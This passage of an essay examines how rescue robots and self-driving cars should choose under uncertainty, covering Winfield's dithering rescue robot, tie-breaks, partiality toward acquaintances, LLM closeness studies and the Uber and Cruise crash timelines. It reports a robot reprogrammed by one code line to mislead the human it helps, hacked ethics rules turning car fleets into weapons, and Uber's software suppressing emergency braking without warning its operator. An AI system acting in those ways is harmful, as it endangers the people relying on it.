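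However, the robot also ignores real differences smaller than the margin. If the other swimmer's chance turns out to be 7 points higher, it keeps going toward the first, which would lose about seven lives in a hundred such rescues. A narrower margin would catch more of these cases but make the robot reverse more often because of fluctuations in its estimates. The robot must consider the time left too, since after two reversals a third would leave too little time to save either swimmer, however much better the other's chances look.

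A later version of the rescuer, described in Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), had a margin of this kind. The experiments used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, with one standing in for a human. The ethical software ran about once a second, considered at most five destinations, and enforced the best one only if its score beat the next best by at least 0.2. This margin was meant to prevent needless switching over small differences. In four experiments, the robot kept itself safe when nothing else was at stake, obeyed an order to go somewhere dangerous, stopped the "human" from reaching a dangerous spot, and disobeyed an order when that was necessary to stop the "human".

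None of these experiments had two people to save. In a balanced dilemma, neither rescue would beat the other by the 0.2 margin, so the software might enforce neither and leave the robot heading for its original goal. A commitment rule can stop a robot from abandoning a rescue, but the robot needs some other mechanism to start one.

A random tie-break can do that. When the options are too close to separate, the robot tosses a coin, which gives each swimmer an even chance. It should then keep to the result unless switching would bring a clear gain. A robot that tossed a new coin every half second would reverse about once a second on average, and in the example above it would probably lose both swimmers. But if a child surfaces beside the swimmer who lost the toss, a robot that could not switch would leave two people to drown.

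Designers may also build in a tie-break without noticing. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine on a simplified five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, so that a program could check every possible course of events. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They used the program to prove that a human in danger never fell in if the robot had a safe path to them. Yet one human never fell in, while the other did in about 72% of cases.

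The ethical rule treated the two humans alike, so it did not cause this outcome. Before either human was in danger, the robot always moved to the same far corner, because no safe square was closer to its goal. From there, the hole lay between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen randomly among equally close squares. A fixed preference that looks harmless in ordinary driving can therefore determine in advance who gets rescued, and the proof about safe paths did not reveal this problem.

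### Buridan's Principle

Even a good tie-break cannot guarantee a decision by the deadline. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argues that no device can be certain of choosing between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously, such as a distance. The paper is named after Jean Buridan, the medieval philosopher associated with a donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay.

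His proof puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 and starts the donkey at some point *x* between them. A(*x*) is the donkey's position after *t* seconds. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, so a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the donkey's position after *t* seconds. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, A(*x*) must therefore pass through every value between 0 and 1. So however large *t* is, there are some starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales after *t* seconds.

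Donkeys do not seem to starve this way, and Lamport thinks the range of fatal starting points is too small to matter when the donkey has days to choose, but a driver at a railway crossing may have only seconds. If he arrives early enough, he crosses before the train, and if he arrives late enough, he waits. By the same argument, some arrival times in between leave his car on the track when the train comes.

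Stopping whenever there is doubt does not solve the problem, because deciding whether there is doubt can also take too long. Random vibration does not solve it either. Vibration makes it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if someone drops the ball at random, a vibration is as likely to keep it on the edge as to knock it off.

Lamport's principle applies even to a rescue robot that tosses a coin if it has not chosen by a certain time, because its circuits must first determine whether it has chosen. But Lamport points out that in a well-designed circuit, the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. If it fell tenfold every millisecond, it would be one in ten billion after ten milliseconds. A designer can therefore make the risk of missing the deadline negligible by triggering the coin toss slightly before the last possible moment.

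This is why the principle is a poor explanation for the robot's behavior in the 2014 experiment. The robot failed in 14 of 33 runs, far too often for continuity to be the cause. Its software reached decisions easily but kept replacing them.

Some machines can also avoid running out of time by removing the deadline. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who has to pass it on the left or the right. If he slows down as he gets closer, he can stop before hitting it and then take as long as he likes to decide. A driverless car with working brakes can often do the same. A rescue robot cannot, because people could drown while it waits.

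### When another look is worth the delay

So far the robot has had nothing useful left to learn. If it lacks an important fact, hesitating may be the right thing to do. Research on bounded computation, which studies how an agent should spend limited time on thinking, offers a general rule: keep thinking or sensing only while the expected improvement in the choice is greater than the expected cost of the delay. For a rescue, the net gain from another look is

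(chance of success with the new information) − (chance of success without it) − (loss from the delay).

Suppose the robot with two swimmers 8 seconds away knows only that one of them is in much better condition. As far as it can tell, whichever swimmer it reaches in time has a 60% chance of surviving. A 3-second scan would reveal which swimmer has a 90% chance and which has 30%. If each second of delay lowers those chances by 2 percentage points, scanning first raises the rescued swimmer's expected chance of surviving by 90 − 60 − 6 = 24 points. The robot should scan, because it will still arrive after 11 seconds, one second before the deadline. If the scan took 5 seconds, the robot would arrive after 13 seconds and save nobody, so it should skip the scan and pick a swimmer at random.

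Now suppose one swimmer has a 62% chance and the other 58%, and the robot has these figures but can't tell which belongs to which swimmer. A 3-second scan would raise the chance of success from 60% to 62%, but the delay would lower it by 6 points, so the robot should go at once. In both examples the robot's estimates are tied at 60%, but only in the first do the swimmers' actual chances differ greatly. The 2014 robot was closer to the second example, because it had the positions of both of the others and could gain very little by comparing them again every half second.

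Applying the rule takes time too. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that machines often have to do complex ethical reasoning in real time, and that most of the systems they surveyed had compromised on this in some way. A designer could do most of the computation beforehand by fixing how long a scan may take at each distance, and have the robot look up the limit. The weak point is the estimate of how much the scan will reveal, which a designer may have to guess for conditions she has never tested.

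### Why Winfield now advises against such robots

Winfield has come to think that people probably should not build robots like his for real use. His main reason comes from another experiment and has little to do with dithering. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had one NAO robot help another, which stood in for a human, choose between two buttons. Only the helper knew which button carried a reward, and it pointed to that button if the other robot headed for the wrong one.

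The helper scored each action by how well things would turn out for the "human". Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that calculated this score. When the score counted only the helper's own reward, the helper went for the winning button itself and ignored the other robot. When they put a minus sign in front of the "human's" score, the helper pointed to the wrong button, making the "human" lose. A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them, so they concluded that building an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one.

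In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield describes three ways ethical robots could go wrong. A dishonest manufacturer might program them to exploit their users. A user or technician might change the ethical settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, in his view, hackers might alter the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons. Encryption and checks against a secure server would help, but he doubts they would stop the most determined attackers. Two years earlier he had believed the benefits outweighed the risks. In *How to make an ethical machine and why we probably shouldn't* (2024), a talk announcement, he called real-world ethical machines "almost certainly a bad idea". He gave a talk with nearly the same title in 2025.

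The experiment shows that a small change in code can make a helpful robot harmful. But leaving out the ethical rules may not make a car much safer from hackers. Winfield accepts that hackers can attack cars without such rules, though he thinks those cars are far harder to turn into weapons. Yet any driverless car has to detect pedestrians and predict where they will walk to avoid hitting them, so it will have much of the machinery that worries him anyway.

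Leaving out the rules also has a drawback in a forced choice. One safeguard Winfield considers would switch off a robot's ethical rules whenever it failed to confirm them with the server. If that happened to the rescue robot in his experiment, it would drive on to its goal without trying to save either of the others.

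## A rescue between someone the machine knows and a stranger

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin imagined a fire from which you can save only one of two people. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Télémaque*, a book Godwin greatly admired. The other is a chambermaid, who turns out to be your mother. Godwin concluded that you must save Fénelon, and asked what magic there could be in the word "my" to change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) calls his grounds consequentialist.

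Godwin claimed both that it doesn't matter whose mother the chambermaid is and that Archbishop Fénelon's usefulness does matter. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. A harbour robot programmed to follow both would have to rank swimmers by how much good they were likely to do, and might let a dishwasher drown to save a surgeon. If usefulness didn't count, Fénelon and the chambermaid would be equal except that she is the rescuer's mother. The harbour robot has a similar choice between the dock worker it has worked beside for months and a stranger.

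According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*, Godwin himself later counted the neglect of feeling and private affections among the errors of his first edition.

Bernard Williams made the best-known reply to this kind of impartiality in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). The You On AI Encyclopedia's *One Thought Too Many* summarises his example, in which a man can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. He saves his wife and justifies it by saying that morality permits people to prefer their loved ones in emergencies. Williams objected that this justification is "one thought too many". The man's wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife, without checking whether he was allowed to.

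The reply works because the man loves his wife. A robot that favours the dock worker does so because of a line of code or something it learned in training, and the worker would have little reason to feel insulted if it checked a rule first. The robot's designer certainly ought to have the extra thought, because she is choosing for people she may never meet and needs a reason she could give to the stranger's family.

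### Whether a machine can have grounds for partiality

In *The ethics of partiality*, Lange (2022) distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. On the permissive view, you may give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, but you may also help the stranger. On the stricter view, you owe more to some people than to others. If your sister and a stranger both need help and you can help only one, you might have to help your sister, even if the stranger's need is more urgent. Most people accept some partiality of both kinds. A few philosophers, most forcefully Shelly Kagan, accept neither kind.

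Philosophers have proposed several reasons for this special treatment. Lange groups the main ones by whether they appeal to the value of a person's projects, of relationships, or of the individuals we are close to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* adds promises, which bind us to particular people because of something we did.

The harbour robot's best claim to a special duty seems to be its shared history with the dock worker. Its logs may cover every shift they have worked together, but they are only a record. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, argues that only loving relationships create special duties, and that between two capable adults these require non-trivial mutual desires. The dock worker may be fond of the robot, but unless the robot has desires about him in return, their months together do not meet this test. An appeal to projects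 also fails, because the harbour robot, like a patrol robot in Jim's position, has no life of its own to build. An appeal to the value of the individual does not favour the dock worker either, since the stranger has that value too.

Proximity doesn't settle whom to rescue either. Someone standing on a riverbank has a duty to help a drowning person because she can, and a woman far away who could save that person by pressing a button would have the same duty. The harbour robot could reach either person in time, so by this reasoning its position gives neither a special claim.

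A promise may be a better reason for the robot to favour someone it knows, because the robot does not have to make the promise itself. A harbour company might promise its workers that its robots will look after them, and a robot could carry that out much as a guard carries out an employer's contract. This gives the company a reason to favour its workers, but it cannot cancel what the company owes to other people. If the company runs the rescue service for a public harbour, the stranger was already entitled to equal treatment, and the company should not have promised anyone else priority. On a private dock, with a robot bought for the staff, the promise is a stronger reason to favour them, just as we expect a mountain guide to look after the clients who hired her before she helps others.

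Consequentialists can also defend partiality by its effects. Henry Sidgwick argued that people do more good overall when they take special care of those close to them, partly because they know what those people need and partly because others come to rely on them. John Stuart Mill thought few things hurt people more than being let down by someone they habitually relied on. These arguments can apply to machines. Dock workers may take risks near the water because they trust the robot, and it may know things about them that help it rescue them. But these reasons depend on the benefits, so if going to the stranger would do slightly more good, counting all the effects on trust, a consequentialist robot has to go to the stranger.

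Another objection concerns the person left out. Lange imagines a society of three people, A, B and C, who owe each other the same duties until A and B become close. From then on, whenever A has to choose between helping B and helping C, A helps B. One reply is that A owes C as much as before, but now owes B more. That may comfort C when A has time to help both, but not when A can save only one of them and C drowns.

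### Favouring someone on another person's behalf

The case for a robot's own partiality is weak, but a machine can also be partial on behalf of an owner, a passenger or a patient. Suppose a father owns a small rescue drone, and his daughter and a stranger are drowning. If he may swim to his daughter first, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to send the drone to her first. The drone, like a rope, has no relationship with her, but her father does, and he is using it to do what he could permissibly do himself.

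Lange describes such permissions as agent-relative, meaning that your permission to favour your friend does not automatically give others permission to favour them. The father may send his own drone to his daughter, but he could not rightly reprogram the harbour's rescue robot to do the same, since it is supposed to serve everybody there.

Ownership can also favour the wrong person. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) notes that the patient, a hospital or a worried relative might have bought a home care robot. If the patient and his visiting daughter both collapse, it would be odd for the robot to abandon him because she paid for it. Being in the robot's care is a better ground for priority than having bought it. *The special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) describes guardianship as one of the relationships that seem to create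 stronger duties than we have towards strangers. A hospital takes on such a duty when it sends a robot home with a patient, and it carries out that duty through the robot.

Michael Cahill, a law professor interviewed in Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder*, suggested that the beauty of robots might be that they "don't have relationships to anybody" and so can make decisions that are better for everyone. He added that a world where robots made all the decisions might seem like a dystopia to us. His first point holds for a robot that serves the public, but a machine that someone has hired or bought does have a relationship to that person. The most common example is a car.

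### Passengers and the people outside the car

In an earlier Robohub poll, readers who said a car should put its passengers first often explained, "I bought the car. It should protect me." Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) tested how widely people hold such views in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, using six online surveys of US residents, each with 182 to 451 people. The paper appeared in *Science* the following year.

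In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths), the median answer was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number saved.

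The 23% doesn't clearly show support for putting passengers first when the numbers are equal, because sacrificing the passenger also meant making the car swerve, and people may have disliked the swerve. The fourth survey suggests they did. Participants gave few points to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another, although no passenger's life was at stake.

In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding in a car alone or with someone else, in some cases a family member. The car could save 10 or 20 pedestrians by sacrificing everyone inside. Participants rated the sacrifice as less moral when a relative was aboard, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66. Their median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative.

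People were also reluctant to have the government regulate such sacrifices. In the sixth survey, 393 participants imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. Even when they imagined riding alone and the sacrifice would save ten pedestrians, the confidence interval for their support for regulation was 36 to 48, below the midpoint. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

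Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, since people want others to ride in cars that minimise deaths but want their own cars to put passengers first. They warn that regulation could lead to more deaths if it delayed the switch to safer cars. Suppose that 1,000 people die each year in crashes caused by human drivers, and that cars that minimise deaths would prevent 90% of these deaths if everyone switched, while cars that put passengers first would prevent 85%. The first kind would save 180 people a year if 20% of drivers bought it, while the second would save 510 if 60% did.

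This is a respectable argument for putting passengers first, but it depends entirely on what buyers will do. The surveys asked people to imagine a product almost none of them had used, and Bonnefon and colleagues say attitudes may change. The argument is also weaker for driverless taxis, because a company buys the fleet and few riders will ask about its crash software before getting in.

It also doesn't show that the passenger has a better claim to be saved. The manufacturer has a duty of care towards people who trust its car with their lives. But favouring the passenger may mean killing the pedestrian, whereas the harbour robot would only fail to rescue someone. Lange reports a view that you may sometimes harm a stranger to give your sister or child help they badly need. That would be a lot to permit a manufacturer to do for its customers, especially when the pedestrian has gained nothing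 from the ride.

### What Mercedes said about saving the one in the car

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager in charge of driver assistance and active safety, seemed to take the passengers' side. He told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car". Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, also reports von Hugo's argument that a car could sacrifice itself to spare people outside, but nobody knows what would happen to them afterwards in the chaos of a crash. He concluded that the car should save the people it knows it can save.

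Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, objected within days. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company complained of an incorrect quotation. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives, that it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, and that German law does not permit choosing one person over another. It also said it was working to avoid such dilemmas altogether. When Jalopnik asked *Car and Driver*, the magazine had heard nothing from Daimler about an error.

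Whatever von Hugo's exact words were, the reason attributed to him favours whoever the car is surest of saving, rather than the passenger as such. He assumed that this would be the passenger, but often it won't be. A passenger has a seat belt, airbags and a metal shell, which a pedestrian lacks. Suppose hitting a wall gives the passenger a 20% chance of dying, while hitting the pedestrian would give the pedestrian an 80% chance. A car that minimises expected harm would hit the wall. To justify hitting the pedestrian, its designers would have to count the passenger's life as worth more than four times the pedestrian's, which would require an argument for partiality.

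Daimler did not explain in its statement what a car that never weighs lives would do when its brakes fail.

### Solving the harbour example

Uncertainty about the stranger works in a similar way in the harbour, where the robot can reach only one of the two people before they drown. Suppose the dock worker's tag recorded when he fell in, and from this the robot estimates that he has a 0.7 chance of surviving if it reaches him. The stranger has no tag, so the robot can only estimate that the stranger's chance is between 0.4 and 0.9.

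The robot needs a rule for handling the missing number. With a *uniform prior*, it treats every value in the range as equally likely and uses the average, (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. With a *worst-case rule*, it uses the lowest value, and with a *best-case rule*, the highest. With a *regret rule*, it works out the most that each choice could fall short of the other and picks the choice with the smaller shortfall. Going to the dock worker could fall short by at most 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and going to the stranger by at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the robot would go to the dock worker. Finally, the robot could compare the two people using only the kinds of facts it has about both.

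| Rule | Dock worker | Stranger | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.70 | 0.65 | Dock worker |
| Worst case | 0.70 | 0.40 | Dock worker |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.20 | 0.30 | Dock worker |
| Best case | 0.70 | 0.90 | Stranger |
| Shared facts only | Equal | Equal | Winner of a lottery |

Three of the five rules send the robot to the dock worker because it has more information about him. None of them gives any weight to his being an acquaintance. The stranger drowns whether the robot acts on this information or on favouritism, and someone watching from the quay could not tell which it was.

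The robot would show actual partiality if it chose the dock worker when it knew the stranger's chance was higher. If the stranger's chance is 0.8, an impartial robot goes to the stranger. To choose the dock worker, the robot must multiply his chance by some weight *w* so that 0.7 × *w* > 0.8, so *w* must be above 1.14. Even this slight preference would lead to ten more deaths, on average, in a hundred such rescues. With a weight of 2, the robot would choose an acquaintance with a chance of 0.46 over a stranger with a chance of 0.9.

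An inspector could look for a hidden weight by swapping the data, so that the stranger has the known chance of 0.7 and the dock worker has the unknown one. An impartial robot with a uniform prior estimates the unknown chance at 0.65, so it now goes to the stranger. A robot that multiplies the dock worker's chance by 1.14 still goes to the dock worker, because 0.65 × 1.14 is about 0.74.

### Which rule a designer could defend

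The worst-case rule is cautious at the stranger's expense. It would send the robot to an acquaintance with a 0.45 chance over a stranger whose chance averages 0.65, losing about twenty more lives in every hundred rescues. It would also repeatedly penalise the same people, because a harbour robot has the least information about visitors and new arrivals. They would be in C's position in Lange's society of three, even though nobody had decided to put them there.

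A uniform prior is better, though less neutral than it looks. Suppose the robot treats every possible *time in the water* as equally likely, instead of every possible chance of survival. If survival falls slowly at first and then faster, the average chance can change. Let the stranger's chance be 0.9 − 0.5*s*², where *s* runs from 0 for someone who has just fallen in to 1 for the longest possible time. The chance still lies between 0.4 and 0.9, but its average is 0.9 − 0.5/3, or about 0.73, so the robot goes to the stranger. The robot's choice therefore depends on which quantity the designer treats as uniform, even when the facts about the two people are the same.

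She can avoid this by using evidence from previous rescues. If the harbour has kept records, they will show how often people survived when nobody knew how long they had been in the water. The calculation should use that survival rate instead of an arbitrary average. If the rate were 0.72, the robot should go to the stranger.

If the robot uses only shared facts, nobody loses merely because it lacks a file on them, but it ignores something true and relevant about the dock worker. If the stranger's chance really averages 0.65, a lottery saves an expected 0.675 lives per rescue, compared with 0.7 for always going to the dock worker, a difference of two or three lives in every hundred rescues. Some people would accept that loss to give strangers an equal chance, and Taurek would not have considered it a loss at all.

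A lottery is much harder to accept when the gap is large. If the dock worker's chance were 0.95, it would be perverse to hold one because the stranger had no tag.

The most defensible rule therefore seems to be to decide by expected chance of survival, fill in missing facts from past records, and hold a lottery when the difference is too small for the machine to trust its estimates. A lottery is reasonable when the chances are 0.70 and 0.65 and the range is as wide as the stranger's. The machine should use facts about the situation, such as time in the water, and not the person's age or fitness. Guidelines that the German government adopted for driverless cars already prohibit distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as Foley & Lardner's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars* reports.

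A public harbour is not entitled to have its robot break ties in favour of someone it knows, though a private owner might be. This rule would save as many lives on average as a lottery, but over a hundred ties it would send the robot to no strangers, while a lottery would send it to about fifty.

The robot could also scan for more information before setting off. On the uniform prior, there is a 60% chance that the stranger's chance of a successful rescue is below 0.7, in which case the robot would go to the dock worker anyway. If it is above 0.7, it averages 0.8. A perfect scan would therefore raise the expected chance of success to (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.74, a gain of 4 percentage points. If each second of delay lowers that chance by 2 points, the scan must take less than two seconds to be worth doing.

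### How language models respond to closeness

A future rescue robot might take its instructions from a language model, an AI system trained on text. The model might have learned in training to weigh acquaintances differently from strangers, without anyone having specified a weight. Two 2026 studies measured how language models respond to closeness. One is about breaking moral rules to help someone, and the other is about reporting crimes. Neither asked a model to choose between two people in danger.

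*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) starts from short dilemmas in which a person can either obey a moral rule or break it. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In the version that tests closeness, the hostages are "your family". Sauter and Schirmer wrote 178 such variations and gave them to 22 models, asking each question 60 times in different wordings and orders. They measured how much closeness raised the probability that a model would choose to break the rule.

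It rose by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and by 0.041 in the dilemmas about killing. Averages by developer ranged from 0.031 for Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.072 for DeepSeek's.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Closeness raised their willingness to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, from about 57% to 69%. This was a larger effect than that of vivid descriptions of suffering (10.5 points) or a clause stating the good that breaking the rule would do (8.3 points). For most models, the clause about consequences had the largest effect.

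So the models seem less partial than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The human figure comes from a smaller set of scenarios than the models' average, and the respondents were mostly young Europeans who were told to follow their first intuition. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), the study of crime reporting, found that the models' own answers diverged. Its 1,296 prompts describe someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness, and the crime has one of four levels of severity. Each of six models answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would.

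On average, the models answered that reporting was right more than 90% of the time, and that they themselves would report at about the same rate. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the offender was a friend or relative. Four human annotators judged 80 of the scenarios. The models' predictions differed from the annotators' answers by an average of 23 percentage points, although the models and annotators ranked the scenarios similarly.

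The models can evidently describe loyalty without giving it much weight in their own answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats this as a possible defect, because many cultures regard duties to family as part of morality. That worry is fair for a model that advises people on their family lives, but giving loyalty little weight would be an advantage in a public rescue robot.

In both studies, the relationship also belonged to a human character in the story, whether it was with the family kidnapped by a gang or the friend who commits the burglary. The results therefore concern partiality on someone else's behalf. They don't show whether a model would treat a dock worker it had worked with differently from anyone else.

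Designers may be able to adjust such tendencies. Sauter and Schirmer found a pattern in the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that corresponded to closeness. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they could strengthen or cancel the effect of closeness, though scores on tests of general ability fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. They tried this on only one model, and designers would still have to decide how much partiality they wanted.

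A researcher could test this more directly with the harbour example by telling a model that it controls the robot, fixing the dock worker's chance at 0.7, and raising the stranger's chance in small steps until the model changes its choice. If the model switches as soon as the stranger's chance passes 0.7, it is giving the dock worker no extra weight. If it switches only at 0.8, it is giving the dock worker about 1.14 times the stranger's weight.

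## Two self-driving car crashes in which the machine lacked the facts

The harbour robot lacks one number about the stranger, but it has identified a person in the water. Two self-driving cars that hit pedestrians had less information. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car never identified the woman crossing its path as a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, another car hit a woman, registered her position incorrectly, and drove on with her underneath it. Investigators have published timelines of both crashes, accurate to fractions of a second, that show which facts the software lacked and which assumptions it used instead.

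### Tempe, March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the Volvo with experimental self-driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates crashes without assigning blame.

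The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, some 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stay still or travel along the next lane |
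| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path |

The sensors were working and kept detecting Herzberg until the crash, but the software failed to predict her movement correctly. To predict where an object is going, a system compares its present position with its earlier ones. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions every time it reclassified the object, so after each change it treated Herzberg as a new object that was standing still. Whenever a classification lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the software predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

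Neither guess included her crossing the road. The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators reported that they occasionally encountered such people.

Treating an unknown speed as zero resembles the best-case rule in the harbour example, because an object standing still in the next lane is no threat. It also led the software, 1.5 seconds before impact, to plan to steer around the pedestrian to the right, the direction she was walking. This was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later. The software could have discarded its old label for her and kept her recorded positions, which did not depend on the label. Uber made this change after the crash.

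### Why the car waited for a second

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back from braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do so, and called the delay "action suppression". The procedure went as follows:

1. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.
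2. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but no alarm told her to.
3. If the hazard remained and the permitted braking could prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits.
4. If the permitted braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

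In Herzberg's case, the car reached the last step 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had spent five of the previous six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. Experimental software often detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode since September 2016. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. Cruise, the company that operated the San Francisco car, had a similar problem. A recall listing, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), covers 1,194 units of Cruise's software because it could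 make a car brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist came up behind.

A designer therefore has to trade false alarms against missed hazards. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *F* the harm from an unnecessary emergency stop, and *M* the extra harm from losing a second when somebody really is there. If a second's wait is enough to expose a false alarm, waiting is better when

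*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Whether a delay is sensible or reckless can depend on how attentive the operator is. Suppose, with invented scores, that *F* is 1 and *M* is 200. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the hazard is real is below about 0.5%. If an attentive operator would prevent the harm in 19 cases out of 20, *M* falls to 10, and waiting is better whenever the chance is below about 9%.

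Uber had become more dependent on that operator a few months earlier, in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The operator in Tempe looked at the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed four contributing causes: Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

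Uber's engineers had decided long before the car encountered Herzberg that it would wait, so for that one second it followed an inaction rule. Uber might describe the wait as abstention, since a human was supposed to take over, but a system that hands a choice to a person should at least alert them. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay can be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable.

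The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Uber's limits made the brakes come on so gradually that braking at once would only have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35, on a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast. With that setting, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which people are much more likely to survive.

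The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber eventually removed the delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said that this had not led to more false alarms. By then, however, Uber had also cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and improved other parts of the software, so the delay may still have been necessary at 45 mph. Uber's experience suggests that driving more slowly is one way to make it practical for a car to react at once.

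### San Francisco, October 2023

The San Francisco car, a driverless Cruise taxi, had nobody in it. A woman crossing a street against the pedestrian signal had passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 22 mph without braking first and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

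Cruise (2024) filed a report on the crash with a California regulator and included a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her a quarter of a second later. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

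The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact. After a side impact, which it treated as less severe, it was to pull the car over to the outermost lane and stop there. It classified the impact by where its sensors had last located the other party. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side of the car.

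Even then, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. The car apparently would not have moved without both errors. It stopped when it did only because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software interpreted as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

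### When the safe default is the dangerous one

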